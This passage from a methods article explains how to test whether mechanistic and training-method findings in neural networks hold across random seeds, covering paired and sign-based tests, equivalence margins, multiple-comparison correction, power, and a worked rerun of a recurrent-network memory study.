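Both calculations assume that the mean of ten differences is roughly normally distributed, but ten values are too few to confirm this. They also assume that the runs are independent. Independence is a reasonable assumption here because each seed generates its own training data, but it fails when every seed splits the same fixed collection into training and test sets. *Beyond Differences* (2026), which compares models that predict how people respond to a treatment, corrects for the resulting correlation. If any two differences have correlation ρ, the squared standard error rises from *s*²/*n* to *s*²(1/*n* + ρ/(1 − ρ)). Even a correlation of 0.1 would raise the standard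 error in the example from 0.012 to 0.017.

### Three tests based on signs

Other common tests use the signs of the differences and don't assume a normal distribution. If removing the ring matters no more than removing a random plane, each difference could just as easily have had the opposite sign. Ten differences have 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024, possible patterns of signs, all equally likely under this hypothesis. Each test counts the patterns that are at least as extreme as the observed one.

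The sign test uses only the number of positive differences. Of the 1,024 possible sign patterns, one has ten positives and ten have nine. Another 11 have nine or ten negatives, so the two-sided p-value for nine positives is 22/1,024, or 0.021.

The Wilcoxon signed-rank test also uses the size order of the differences. The researcher ranks them from 1 (smallest) to 10 (largest), ignoring signs, then adds up the ranks of the negative ones. The only negative difference, −0.01, is also the smallest in size, so the total is 1. Only two of the 1,024 possible sign patterns give a total of 0 or 1. Including the same two patterns with every sign flipped makes four, so p = 4/1,024, or 0.004.

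The sign-flip test uses the actual sizes of the differences. It recalculates the mean for every pattern of signs and counts the means at least as far from zero as the observed 0.061. The mean is 0.063 when every difference is positive and 0.061 when only the smallest is negative. Making any other difference negative brings the mean below 0.061. The same four patterns therefore count, these two and their sign-reversed versions, and p is again 0.004.

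| Test | Two-sided p | What it assumes | What it ignores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paired t | 0.0006 | Independent runs and a roughly normal mean | How many runs show the effect |
| Sign | 0.021 | Independent runs, with either sign equally likely if there is no effect | How large the differences are |
| Wilcoxon | 0.004 | Independent runs, with differences symmetric around zero if there is no effect | The sizes, apart from their order |
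| Sign-flip | 0.004 | All patterns of signs equally likely if there is no effect | Whether one run produces most of the mean |

The last two tests need symmetry, which pairing alone doesn't guarantee, as *Topological Dynamics Under Non-Stationary Supervision* (2026) points out. *Certified Topological Interaction in Neural Representations* (2026) gives a condition that guarantees it: the two arms must be exchangeable within each pair, so that swapping their labels would make no difference. If the ring's plane were no different from a random one, the researcher's two removals would meet this condition.

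Averaging the results from many random planes in each network is the usual way to make the control more precise, but it can undermine the symmetry. The averaging is useful because a single random removal can be misleading. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026), a one-billion-parameter Pythia model scored 36% on a test of continuing repeated patterns after one random set of attention heads was removed, but averaged 8% with eight other random sets. However, if removing a random plane usually does little harm but occasionally does a lot, most planes will fall slightly below the average harm and a few will fall far above it. Differences from the average are then lopsided even when the ring is no different from a random plane.

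Ranking avoids this problem. *Refit the Probe* (2026) compares the damage from removing a chosen direction with the damage from removing each of 500 random directions in the same layer. If *k* of the random removals do at least as much damage, p is (*k* + 1)/501. This tests the claim in only one network. To generalize to others, the researcher could record the ring's rank in each of the ten runs and test those ranks.

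The choice of test can matter a great deal. Suppose, as an extreme case, that nine runs had given 0.001 and the tenth 0.601. The mean would still be 0.061, but its standard error would be 0.06, and the t-test would give p = 0.34. The other three tests would each give p = 0.002, because all ten values are positive. These results would suggest that the signs are unlikely to be chance, but they would not show that removing the ring typically adds 11 degrees of error.

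Because the tests can disagree this much, the researcher should choose the main one before seeing the results. The decision rule for the ring is about the mean, so the t interval is a natural choice, with the sign-flip test as a check. For the memory comparison, Reveron-Fonseca used the sign-flip test for the verdict and the t interval as the check. His 15-point minimum also keeps a tiny but consistent difference from counting as a success.

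### Ten out of ten

If run 10 had given 0.01 instead of −0.01, all ten runs would have agreed, and the sign test would have given p = 2/1,024, or 0.002. That is strong evidence against a 50:50 split between positive and negative runs. It is much weaker evidence that nearly every run shows the effect. If a share *q* of all possible runs has a positive difference, ten fresh runs all have one with probability *q*<sup>10</sup>:

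| Share of all runs with a positive difference | Chance that ten out of ten are positive |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 69% | 2.5% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |

If all ten runs show the effect, the exact 95% interval for the share of all possible runs that would show it is about 69% to 100%. At the lower limit, the chance of getting ten out of ten is 2.5%. Ten out of ten is therefore compatible with a training method that fails to produce the effect in three runs out of ten. For the actual result of nine out of ten, the interval is about 56% to 99.7%.

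The claim that removing the ring increases the error can mean that it does so on average, in most runs, or in every run. The ten runs support the claim about the average well. They only just support the claim about most runs, because the interval for the share of runs in which the error increases begins slightly above half. No number of runs can prove the claim about every run, though one clear exception refutes it.

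Run 10 may be such a failure, but its difference of −0.01 is small enough to come from random disturbances during the test. The researcher can check by testing that network on many more trajectories and with more random planes. These tests would show whether the network depends on the ring, though they would not add new runs.

Whether a run "shows the effect" also depends on the smallest difference that counts. If the minimum is 5 degrees, or 0.028, run 4 fails as well, so eight of the ten runs show the effect, with an interval from 44% to 97%. The researcher should set this minimum in advance too.

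The difference for the next network could fall well outside the interval for the mean. If the differences are roughly normal, a 95% prediction interval for one new run is 0.061 ± 2.26 × 0.037 × √1.1, or about −0.03 to 0.15. Another negative result would therefore not be surprising, even though the average is clearly positive.

P-values also can't distinguish large unanimous leads from small ones. *Multi-Scale Structural Features for Continual, Comprehensible Visual Recognition* (2026) compares an image-recognition system with other methods over ten paired seeds. The system beat most of them on every seed, so each of those Wilcoxon tests gave the smallest possible p-value, 0.002. The paper describes the unanimous result as arguably more informative than the p-value. It also reports a method that beat the system on nine of ten seeds, with a rank total of 1. The p-value is 0.004, as in the ring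 example, and the paper counts this result against its own system.

### What pairing gains

In terms of the arms' standard deviations, σ<sub>A</sub> and σ<sub>B</sub>, and the correlation ρ between their scores, the earlier formula for the variance of the mean difference over *n* pairs becomes

(σ<sub>A</sub>² + σ<sub>B</sub>² − 2ρσ<sub>A</sub>σ<sub>B</sub>) / *n*.

With equal standard deviations, the variance of the paired difference is 1 − ρ times the variance from unrelated runs. A correlation of 0.5 therefore halves the variance, as doubling the number of runs would. *FlowCred* (2026), on text-to-video generation, uses the same formula to justify comparing candidate prompts on matched random seeds.

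Pairing seeds can make an interval much narrower. Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, trained a simulated government to set taxes, with and without the option of paying a universal basic income, using the same 22 seeds for both versions. When the government aimed for both high output and low inequality, the option lowered a standard measure of wealth inequality by 0.039. The paired 95% interval ran from −0.052 to −0.027. Treating the same runs as unrelated gave −0.097 to 0.018, which includes zero. For output per person, the two versions' scores had a correlation of 0.993, and pairing made the interval ten times narrower. Without pairing, that would take about a hundred times as many runs.

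Sharma suggests that training may settle into one of a few kinds of tax policy, with the seed largely determining which one. Adding the basic income would then change the details within that policy. If so, pairing worked because the two arms in each pair were nearly the same system.

Arms with different architectures may share much less. Their initial weights may not match, because layers of different shapes use the random draws differently. The data order may still match, but this helps only if an order that suits one network also suits the other. Sharma warns that a seed may even control different random processes in different algorithms.

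Pairing can also fail when the architectures are identical. Knopov and Shvai found the negative correlations mentioned earlier when they compared two optimizers and two activation functions in small image classifiers. They calculated that showing equivalence would take 36 and 28 training runs in total with matched seeds, compared with 28 and 20 with unrelated seeds. Both calculations are rough because each correlation is based on only ten pairs.

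If the correlation within pairs is zero, pairing tends to make the interval slightly wider. The t multiplier is 2.26 for ten differences but 2.10 for two separate groups of ten, which provide more information about the spread. The paired interval is usually narrower only when the correlation is at least a little over 0.1. But if the pairs share random inputs, the researcher shouldn't switch to the unpaired test just because it gives a more favorable result.

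Pairing inside one network is usually stronger because both measurements use the same trained weights. A network that stores headings poorly will probably have a large error after either removal, and subtracting one error from the other cancels this shared weakness. Suppose that, across networks, the errors have a standard deviation of 0.06 after removing the ring and 0.05 after removing a random plane, with a correlation of 0.8 between them. The paired differences then have a standard deviation of 0.036, close to the value in the example. If the researcher had instead removed the ring from ten networks and random planes from ten others, the difference between one network from each group would have a standard deviation of 0.078, and matching the precision of ten pairs would take 47 networks in each group.

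Some variation remains because networks really do depend on the ring to different degrees, and no form of pairing removes it.

### Showing that something has no cost

Many mechanism papers also report that an intervention leaves something unharmed. The angle researcher might claim that training with noise helps the ring form without making the network less accurate. A nonsignificant difference in accuracy doesn't support this claim, because a small or noisy study will often miss a real drop.

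The multi-scale recognition study, for example, correctly reports that none of three altered versions of its system differs significantly from the baseline (p = 0.64, 0.39 and 0.34), but this doesn't show that the versions perform equally well.

An equivalence test requires evidence that a difference is small, rather than treating no difference as the default. The researcher first sets an equivalence margin, then tries to rule out differences larger than the margin in either direction. The usual method, two one-sided tests, uses one test for each direction. If each test is run at the 5% level, both succeed exactly when the 90% interval for the mean difference lies inside the margin. The interval is 90%, not 95%, because each end corresponds to a separate 5% test.

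Suppose the researcher sets a margin of 0.015, or 2.7 degrees, and training with noise raises the average error by 0.004 over ten pairs. The conclusion depends on the spread:

| Standard deviation of the differences | Ordinary paired t-test | 90% interval | Within ±0.015? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.012 | p = 0.32 | −0.003 to 0.011 | Yes |
| 0.030 | p = 0.68 | −0.013 to 0.021 | No |

The second result has the higher p-value but is worse evidence of equivalence, because a cost of 0.02 is still plausible.

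A difference can also be real but too small to matter. Knopov and Shvai compared two learning rates on film reviews over 25 pairs. One rate's accuracy was 0.0084 higher, with a 90% interval from 0.0067 to 0.0101. The difference was clearly above zero, yet the two rates were equivalent within a margin of 0.02. They were not equivalent within a margin of 0.01, because the upper end of the interval exceeded it by 0.0001. Someone who chose the margin after seeing this interval could get either answer.

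Knopov and Shvai argue that the margin should be the smallest difference that would change a practical decision. In one of their examples, they judged that an improvement below 0.01 wouldn't justify using a new sampling method that was harder to implement and tune. For the angle network, a sensible margin might be an error small enough that the network could still perform its task. Setting the margin at the smallest difference the study can detect would make equivalence easier to claim in a noisier study.

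A one-sided test is enough to support a claim that a change does no harm, since an improvement is welcome. Safaai, Reddy and Sabatini (2026) used such a noninferiority test in *Conditioned Direct Feedback Alignment via Activity and Error Geometry*. They studied networks that send errors back to their hidden layers through fixed random connections. Rescaling the weight updates according to the activity in each layer improved accuracy but took extra computation, so they tried rescaling only during the first quarter of training. They allowed an accuracy loss of up to 0.5 percentage points and required measured training time to fall by at least 20%. The shorter treatment met both criteria over ten paired seeds, with an accuracy loss of 0.16 points (one-sided 95% upper limit 0.40) and a reduction in training time of about a third.

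Equivalent averages don't rule out rare failures. If training with noise makes one network in ten collapse, ten runs will include no collapse 35% of the time. The spread will then look small, and the averages may pass the equivalence test even though the true average difference exceeds the margin. Knopov and Shvai therefore recommend checking the individual runs for failures first, but note that a short series without failures doesn't rule them out.

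### Several endpoints

Testing many endpoints raises the same problem as trying many subspaces. With 21 independent tests and no real effects, the chance of at least one result below 0.05 is 66%. Holm's method keeps this chance at or below 5%, even when the tests are related. The researcher multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first product above 0.05. That test and all later ones count as failures.

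Safaai and colleagues registered 21 paired t-tests over ten seeds. Sixteen of the individual 95% intervals excluded zero, but only nine effects remained significant after Holm's correction. Two of the nine went against the researchers' predictions. They had expected rescaling by activity to help on images with distracting backgrounds, but it made the loss significantly worse on both image sets they constructed.

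The correction also changed the conclusion about a second form of rescaling, based on the errors sent to each layer. Adding it early in training raised accuracy by 0.38 points, with an individual interval from 0.02 to 0.75, but the corrected p-value was 0.315. Safaai and colleagues call this a small positive estimate with insufficient evidence and don't conclude that the effect is zero.

This second method would still have failed if the study had treated each claim as a single test and applied Holm's method across the claims. The method had to pass five tests together, and all five individual intervals were favourable. Those tests need no correction among themselves, because requiring all of them to succeed already makes a false success less likely. Taken alone, the five-part claim would have had a p-value of about 0.04, the largest of the five. But at least one of the study's other claims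 had weaker evidence, so Holm's method would have required a p-value of 0.025 or lower.

With ten runs, the exact tests can barely reach significance after correction for multiple tests. Even when all ten differences have the same sign, the p-value of 0.002 rises to 0.041 if it is the smallest among 21 tests. Under the same correction, the ring's sign-flip p-value of 0.004 would rise to 0.082 and no longer be significant, while its t-test p-value would rise to only about 0.012 and remain significant. The t-test's lower p-value depends on the normal assumption holding far into the tails, where ten runs provide almost no information. The problem is worse with five runs. *Topological Dynamics Under Non-Stationary Supervision* had two effects with the same sign in all five, and correction for seven tests raised each p-value from 0.0625 to 0.4375.

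It is better to name one or two main endpoints and describe the rest as exploratory. The correction for multiple comparisons should count every planned test, even those the researcher never runs. Otherwise, dropping an unpromising endpoint late in a study would make the remaining ones look stronger. Reveron-Fonseca planned three main comparisons and ran two, but still corrected for three.

### Showing every seed

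Ten paired differences fit in one line of a table, so there is rarely a good reason to leave them out. With the full list, readers can run a different test, apply a different minimum effect or see whether one run dominates. In the ring example, no run accounts for more than 18% of the total, and leaving out any one run keeps the mean between 0.056 and 0.069.

For larger cohorts, a plot works better. *Consensus Within, Competition Between* (Ullah, Acharya and Khojasteh, 2026) compares teams of language models defending a simulated area from 30 starting positions. It plots each paired difference as a grey circle, enlarged where several positions gave the same value, and adds the mean and its t interval. Separate bars for each team would have hidden how often the better team lost. When a study has several endpoints, labeling the points by seed also lets readers see whether the same run is unusual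 on each one.

Qureshi (2026), in *Information Limits of Replay-Free Recurrent State Migration*, provides a striking example of what a mean can hide. When a recurrent network gets new weights in mid-sequence, its hidden state still reflects the old ones. Qureshi compared ways of storing some extra information so that the new network could reconstruct the state it would have reached by reading the whole sequence itself. Two of them, degree-three memory and cubic interpolation, used equal amounts of storage. The table gives their squared prediction errors on an artificial task, relative to the size of the correct outputs, for systems fitted from five seeds:

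| Seed | Keeping the old network | Degree-three memory (millionths) | Cubic interpolation (millionths) | Interpolation error ÷ memory error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.068 | 0.28 | 15.7 | 57 |
| 1 | 0.044 | 3.41 | 82.3 | 24 |
| 2 | 0.005 | 0.85 | 0.37 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.003 | 0.08 | 0.57 | 7 |
| 4 | 0.550 | 103 | 765 | 7 |

The mean error of degree-three memory is 21.5 millionths, but seed 4 supplied 95.7% of the sum, and the median was only 0.85 millionths. The mean is far above the error in four of the five systems and below it in the fifth.

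Seed 4 also accounts for most of the difference between methods. Interpolation's mean error is eight times that of degree-three memory, but a paired t-test on the raw errors gives a p-value of about 0.3. Since the errors differ by factors of hundreds, ratios are easier to interpret. Averaging their logarithms gives a typical ratio of about 8, with a 95% interval from 0.8 to 78 and a p-value of about 0.07. Degree-three memory was better on four of five seeds and is probably the better method, but five runs leave its advantage very uncertain. A researcher who plans to use logarithms should say so in advance, because the typical ratio and the average error measure different things.

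The ranking of the two methods reversed on a language task, where interpolation had the lower mean error in reconstructing the hidden state (0.00053 against 0.00075). But its error was lower on only three of five seeds. Qureshi reports p-values of 0.475 from the paired t-test and 0.75 from the sign-flip test, and claims no advantage for either method.

Seed 4 also looks less unusual when compared with its own baseline. Keeping the old network gave by far the largest error on that seed, so there was much more error to remove. Qureshi therefore calculated what percentage of the possible improvement each method achieved on each seed. Full replay, in which the new network reads the entire sequence again, counted as 100%. Degree-three memory achieved 99.981% on seed 4 and 99.982% on seed 2.

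## How many runs are enough, and what can be done when ten cost too much?

Ten runs were enough to detect the effect of removing the ring because that effect was large compared with the variation between networks. The mean difference was 11 degrees, with a standard deviation of 6.7. If those were the true values, a paired t-test on ten new runs would be significant more than 99% of the time. But ten is an arbitrary round number that is practical when the networks are small, and a subtler effect needs more runs.

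The table shows how large the true mean difference must be for a two-sided paired t-test at the 5% level to detect it 80% of the time:

| Runs | Detectable mean, in standard deviations | In the ring example | Smallest possible sign-test p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.3 | 22 degrees | 0.25 |
| 5 | 1.7 | 11 degrees | 0.063 |
| 6 | 1.4 | 10 degrees | 0.031 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 7 degrees | 0.002 |
| 20 | 0.66 | 4 degrees | below 0.001 |
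| 34 | 0.50 | 3 degrees | below 0.001 |

Ten runs give 80% power only if the true mean difference is about as large as the standard deviation of the differences. An effect half that size would reach significance only 29% of the time, so a failure to replicate it would be weak evidence against it. Detecting this smaller effect with 80% power takes 34 runs.

Five runs would probably have been enough to detect the ring's effect with a t-test, but a sign test could not have detected it, because even five unanimous runs give p = 0.0625. Six runs can reach 0.031, but only if all six agree, which happens 53% of the time if 90% of all possible runs show the effect. At that same rate, nine runs pass the sign test slightly more often than ten (77% against 74%), because both allow only one exception and a tenth run adds another chance of a second.

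When a decision rule sets a minimum effect size, more runs don't always raise the chance of meeting it. The rule for the ring required an observed mean of at least 5 degrees. If the true mean were exactly 5 degrees, the observed mean would be below that about half the time, however many networks the researcher trained.

### From a margin to a number of runs

A claim that two arms are practically equal needs its own calculation. Knopov and Shvai give a formula for the number of runs per arm:

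*n* ≥ 2*s*²(*z*<sub>1</sub> + *z*<sub>2</sub>)² / *δ*²

Here *s* is the standard deviation between runs of one arm, estimated from a small pilot, and *δ* is the equivalence margin. For tests at the 5% level, *z*<sub>1</sub> is 1.645. For 80% power, *z*<sub>2</sub> is 1.282, because the remaining 20% chance of failure splits evenly between the two ends of the margin. The formula then reduces to about 17*s*²/*δ*², so halving the margin quadruples the number of runs. For small cohorts, Knopov and Shvai replace the normal values with t values, which adds a run or two, and they set a minimum of five runs.

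The formula assumes that the true difference is zero and that the two arms have separate seeds. For matched pairs, the researcher drops the factor of 2 and uses the standard deviation of the paired differences. With the margin of 0.015 from the earlier example of training with noise, this calculation gives about 8 pairs if that standard deviation is 0.012 and about 36 if it is 0.030.

Knopov and Shvai developed the method after Knopov's earlier two-run comparison of two ways of training image models failed to settle whether they were equivalent. The average scores were 0.702 and 0.708, which differ by less than the margin of 0.01, but the 90% interval for the difference ran from −0.032 to 0.043. In simulations with the same spread between runs, two runs per method established equivalence only about 3% of the time, even when the methods were exactly equal.

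Reaching 80% power would have taken 12 runs per method. It would have taken only the minimum of five with a margin of 0.02, and 45 with a margin of 0.005. If the true difference were the 0.0056 that Knopov observed, a test with 12 runs would succeed only 36% of the time, and reaching 80% power would take about 42 runs.

Even the figure of 12 is very rough, because it relies on a standard deviation estimated from four runs. Assuming normally distributed results, the 95% range for the required number of runs is 4 to about 430. Knopov and Shvai therefore recommend a pilot of four to six runs per arm, which the final test should exclude.

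They tried this procedure on a public collection of 1,000 small image classifiers that differ only in their seed. They drew five runs per arm as a pilot, applied the formula, then drew a fresh cohort of the recommended size. Both arms came from the same collection, so the true difference was zero:

| Margin | Runs per arm for 80% power | Median recommendation from the pilot | Success rate | Median recommendation from the upper bound | Success rate |
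|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0173 | 12 | 9 | 66% | 14 | 80% |
| 0.01 | 33 | 24 | 60% | 39 | 78% |

About two-thirds of the pilots underestimated the number of runs needed. A variance estimated from a few runs is more often too low than too high, and this collection also contains a minority of unusually poor runs that a small pilot tends to miss. The remedy, shown in the last two columns, is to use the upper 80% confidence limit for the variance in the formula instead of the estimate. With five runs in each arm, this multiplies the variance by about 1.7. The average total number of runs, including the pilot, rose from 34 to 50 at the wider margin and from 77 to 121 at the narrower one. This trial used one collection of tiny networks, so the exact success rates may not carry over to other models.

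In a study of a mechanism, the discovery cohort can also serve as the pilot, since its runs stay out of the test anyway. But three paired differences give a very rough estimate of the spread, so applying the same confidence limit would multiply their variance by 4.5.

The number of runs needed can also differ widely between tasks. Knopov and Shvai applied the formula to 25 language models with a margin of one percentage point. Classifying film reviews needed five runs per arm, while a small test of whether one sentence follows from another needed 636 because accuracy on it varied so much between seeds.

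### Two out of three

Researchers who can afford only a few runs often count successes instead of testing a mean. A common rule requires the mechanism to appear in at least two of three new networks. If a share *q* of all possible runs has it, the chance of passing is 3*q*² − 2*q*³. The table compares this with two stricter rules:

| Share of all runs with the mechanism | Passes 2 of 3 | Passes 3 of 3 | Passes 8 of 10 |
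|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 22% | 3% | 0.2% |
| 50% | 50% | 13% | 5% |
| 70% | 78% | 34% | 38% |
| 90% | 97% | 73% | 93% |

The two-of-three rule rarely rejects a mechanism that nearly every run has, but half the time it accepts one that only half of all runs have. Requiring all three successes is stricter, but it rejects more than a quarter of mechanisms that 90% of runs share. Requiring eight successes in ten runs separates mechanisms that 90% of runs share from those that half share well. After two successes in three runs, the 95% interval for the share of all runs that have the mechanism is 9% to 99%.

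Liu and Chen used a two-of-three rule to choose the size of their patches to a model of two colliding objects. They first trained three development networks to find how many directions in the 192-number hidden state a patch needed to change one component of an object's velocity. Of the eight sizes they tried, from 1 to 32, four was the smallest that passed in at least two of the three networks. They then froze the procedure, trained three fresh networks from new seeds, and used the procedure to fit four directions separately for each network.

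To pass, a fresh network had to follow the intended new course in at least 80% of 256 test cases without a collision, and separately in at least 80% of 256 cases in which the unedited objects would have collided:

| Fresh network | Success without a collision | Success with a collision | Passes both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87% | 91% | Yes |
| 2 | 100% | 92% | Yes |
| 3 | 71% | 97% | No |

The claim passed the registered rule. The third network's failure is probably not due to chance in which test cases were drawn, since 71% is about three standard errors below 80%. That network had the highest success rate of the three when there was a collision.

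The percentages are more informative than the verdict. In all three networks, the patch produced the intended motion in most cases, while random patches of the same size passed in none. The evidence that the patch has a specific effect is therefore fairly consistent, but there is much weaker evidence that it reaches 80% in both situations in most networks. Liu and Chen also applied patches at four other moments, and two of the three networks passed every time. Those results extend the claim to other moments in the same networks but add no new runs.

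A counting rule also depends on what counts as a success. In Liu and Chen's separate test of position, which used only the three development networks, the position patch passed the basic accuracy test in all three, but so did a random patch and no patch at all. In every network, the position patch also failed the comparison with a patch meant for the wrong object. Counting only the accuracy test, three successes out of three would have looked better than the velocity result while giving no evidence that the patch did anything.

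### A t-test on three seeds

A t-test can give a very small p-value with three runs, but that result depends almost entirely on the assumption that the differences are normally distributed. In *Mechanisms of Misgeneralization in Physical Sequence Modeling*, Nishi, Tang and colleagues (2026) used such tests and stated this assumption. They studied models that generate motion, such as paths through a maze. When they trained a model on paths whose lengths were evenly spread over a range, each generated path looked plausible, but the paths were too long on average.

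Nishi and colleagues attribute the shift to small local errors that change the measured quantity more in one direction than the other. To predict the shift, they replaced short pieces of the training paths with similar pieces from other paths, added a little noise and measured the altered paths. They scaled these changes to match the overall size of the trained model's errors, but did not use the errors' direction.

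They compared distributions by total variation, the share of probability that would have to move to turn one into the other. For each of three training seeds, they subtracted the prediction's distance from the model's actual output from the model's distance from the intended distribution. A positive difference means that the prediction was better than assuming no shift. The tent and logistic maps are simple formulas that generate each number in a sequence from the one before:

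| Task | Model's shift | Prediction's error | Paired difference | One-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tent map | 0.186, 0.193, 0.204 | 0.036, 0.084, 0.056 | 0.150, 0.109, 0.148 | 0.005 |
| Logistic map | 0.097, 0.155, 0.133 | 0.032, 0.108, 0.102 | 0.065, 0.047, 0.031 | 0.020 |
| Maze | 0.361, 0.431, 0.392 | 0.113, 0.179, 0.139 | 0.248, 0.252, 0.253 | below 0.001 |

All nine differences are positive, but a one-sided sign test on any one task would still give p = 0.125, the lowest value possible with three runs. The t-test gives lower p-values because it also uses the sizes of the differences. For the maze, the mean difference is about 164 standard errors from zero, because the three differences happen to lie within 0.005 of each other. Three values can't establish that the true spread is so small. Even if the differences are normally distributed, the upper 95% confidence limit for the standard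 deviation is about six times the estimate.

A spread six times larger would still be tiny compared with a difference of 0.25, so the maze result looks solid whatever its exact p-value. The two logistic map results are less certain. Nishi and colleagues ran ten of these tests, five on predictions and five on a method for reducing the shift, and neither logistic map result would remain significant after Holm's correction.

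Occasional failed runs can do more harm than a modest departure from the normal curve. Suppose that nine runs in ten favor one arm by about 0.02 and the tenth favors the other by 0.18, so that the true mean difference is zero. A sample of three runs will include no failures 73% of the time. The three differences will then be positive and similar, which gives a very small p-value, so the false-alarm rate is about 73% instead of 5%.

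### When retraining is too expensive

Even three full training runs may not be feasible for a large language model. One alternative is to use models that others have already trained from several seeds, such as PolyPythias or MultiBERTs, which contains 25 separately pretrained copies of the language model BERT. The classifiers in Knopov and Shvai's trial come from a model zoo, a collection that also includes smaller sets trained with other settings.

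These collections let researchers test what they would have concluded from a small cohort. With ten matched pairs from the zoo, Knopov and Shvai established that two optimizers were equivalent within 0.01, as were two activation functions. They then analyzed every subset of those pairs. Only 2 to 4% of the two-pair subsets and 7 to 9% of the five-pair subsets led to the same conclusion.

A public collection of runs suits claims about dependence, because anyone can ablate part of a finished network. It is much less useful for comparing training methods, since it includes only the methods its makers chose. The runs may also not be fresh, because a researcher who has read papers about the ten Pythia runs already knows something about how they behave. It helps to set some runs aside before looking at any. Using three of the Pythia runs for discovery leaves seven for the test, and if all seven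 agree, the sign-test p-value is 0.016. The result applies to the architecture and training text of those runs, which may differ from those of the model the researcher cares about.

Another option is to train many small versions of an expensive model. This can show whether a mechanism depends on the seed at that size, but both the mechanism and its variability may differ in a larger model. Trott found that 1-back heads formed at about the same time in Pythia models of four sizes, while Bali and colleagues found that the middle layers became less stable as models got deeper. Effect sizes can change too. *ERRAND* (Wu, Ding and Huang, 2026) studies how an agent built on a language model should use a limited number of actions to recheck stored facts that may be out of date. Its method beat a policy of always checking the most doubtful fact by 10.0 percentage points with an 8-billion-parameter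 model, but by only 2.1 points with a 4-billion-parameter one. A run-count calculation based on the larger gap would have given far too few runs for the smaller model. A few runs at full size, even two, are therefore a useful check on many small ones.

Researchers can also keep one pretrained model and repeat only the last stage, usually fine-tuning (further training on a particular task). This misses the variation that comes from pretraining. MultiBERTs fine-tuned each of its 25 pretrained models from five seeds, which lets researchers measure how much is missed. In Knopov and Shvai's analysis, the pretraining seed accounted for 38% of the variance in accuracy on two tasks and 13% on a third. The rest came from fine-tuning, so repeating only that stage captured most of the variation in accuracy.

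Fine-tuning more copies of one pretrained model doesn't average out the variation from pretraining, however. If pretraining accounts for 38% of the variance, ten fine-tuned copies estimate the average accuracy over all pretraining seeds only about as precisely as 2.3 fully independent runs. Comparing two fine-tuning methods on the same pretrained model removes this error only to the extent that pretraining affects both methods equally. And if the mechanism forms during pretraining, all ten copies inherit it from the same run, so they can't show how often pretraining produces it.

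A researcher who doesn't know how many runs are needed can start small and register a rule for adding more. Wu and colleagues did this when comparing checking policies, with each seed giving a new simulated run of an agent. Under their rule, they would add seeds if the forecast number of matched cases was below 480. They expected 462 cases from five seeds, 739 from eight and 1,016 from eleven. The advantage was 4.2 points over eight seeds (95% interval 2.5 to 6.0) and 4.9 points over all eleven (3.3 to 6.6). These are not independent replications, because the eleven seeds include the first eight. Because the agent's language model stayed fixed, neither cohort tests whether another training run would give the same result.

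This rule depended on the expected amount of data, not on whether the first result looked good, so it didn't raise the false-alarm rate. A rule that depends on the first result needs a stricter threshold. For example, a researcher might test after ten runs and, if the result isn't significant, add ten more and test all twenty. Requiring p below 0.025 each time keeps the total false-alarm rate at or below 5%. If the true mean equals the standard deviation of the differences, the first test is significant about 68% of the time, so the second ten runs are needed only about a third of the time. However, cohorts that stop early tend to overstate the effect, because the first test is more likely to be significant when the first ten runs overstate it by chance.

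## What happened when findings were rerun on fresh seeds?

In fresh-seed reruns published in 2026, some findings held in every new run, one held in direction but not in all its details, and others failed or were hard to test. Within a single study, the main claim may hold while a side claim fails.

### Confirmed: a memory that resists noise

The September 2026 version of Mo's study gives the fullest account of a rerun. His recurrent networks track two angles, each represented as a position on its own circle in the hidden state. The squares of the two radii always add up to 2. Noise moves the state at every step, and a movement of a given size changes the angle more on a smaller circle, so the variance that noise adds to an angle per step is proportional to 1/*r*², where *r* is the radius. Training starts with one radius eight times the other. The smaller radius is then about 0.18, and noise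 adds 32.5 times as much variance to that angle as it would on a circle of radius 1.

Mo's claim is that more equal circles give better memory under noise, and that a suitable training objective will produce them. His covariance objective adds a penalty to the ordinary training loss:

½(1/*r*<sub>1</sub>² + 1/*r*<sub>2</sub>²) − 1

The penalty is zero when the circles are equal and 15.5 at the start of training. Mo chose its weight from three candidates using two pilot seeds, looking only at noise-free scores. None brought the ratio of the radii down to his first target of 1.5, so he relaxed the target to 2.5 before scoring the first six sets of networks.

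In those six sets, simply training with noise had seemed to improve memory without reducing accuracy in noise-free tests. But the sets were not properly independent, because their random streams overlapped, as described earlier. Mo corrected this fault in the rerun and kept the same architecture, penalty weight, learning rates and number of updates. He recorded hashes of the code before he scored any new network. He did not register the protocol with an outside service, so readers have only his own records as evidence of the order of events.

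Mo trained five arms from each of twenty new seeds. All hundred networks finished, and he replaced none. He then tested each one on 1,000 trajectories of 256 steps, four times as long as those in training. The score is the typical (root-mean-square) error at the end, in radians, for whichever angle the network remembers worse:

| Arm | Final ratio of radii | Error with noise | Error without noise |
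|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio fixed at 8 | 8.00 | 0.845 | 0.103 |
| Learned radii, ordinary training | 8.07 | 0.852 | 0.103 |
| Learned radii, trained with noise | 1.76 | 0.232 | 0.121 |
| Learned radii, covariance objective | 1.76 | 0.229 | 0.103 |
| Radii fixed as equal | 1.00 | 0.179 | 0.103 |

In the main comparison, the covariance objective lowered the noisy error relative to ordinary training in all twenty pairs, by an average of 0.623 radians (36 degrees), with a 95% interval from 0.616 to 0.630. The differences had a standard deviation of 0.015, so three runs would have been plenty to detect this effect.

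The covariance objective also met the clean-error margin. It changed the error in the noise-free tests by less than a ten-millionth of a radian, and the margin allowed up to 0.01 radians. This part of the test was not very demanding, because Mo designed the networks so that changing only the radii doesn't change their noise-free answers.

The claim that noise training does not raise the noise-free error did not replicate. Noise training lowered the noisy error almost as much, by 0.620 radians, and again in all twenty pairs. But it raised the noise-free error by 0.018 radians, or about one degree, with an interval from 0.006 to 0.031. A true increase is therefore likely, although it may still be smaller than the margin of 0.01. If the true increase is 0.018 and the spread is the same as in the new runs, six independent pairs would give a significant result only about 30% of the time, so the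 six original sets could easily have missed it.

Noise training and the covariance objective ended with nearly the same ratio of radii, so the geometry can't explain the extra error. A plausible reason is that noise also disturbed the updates to the rest of the network's weights.

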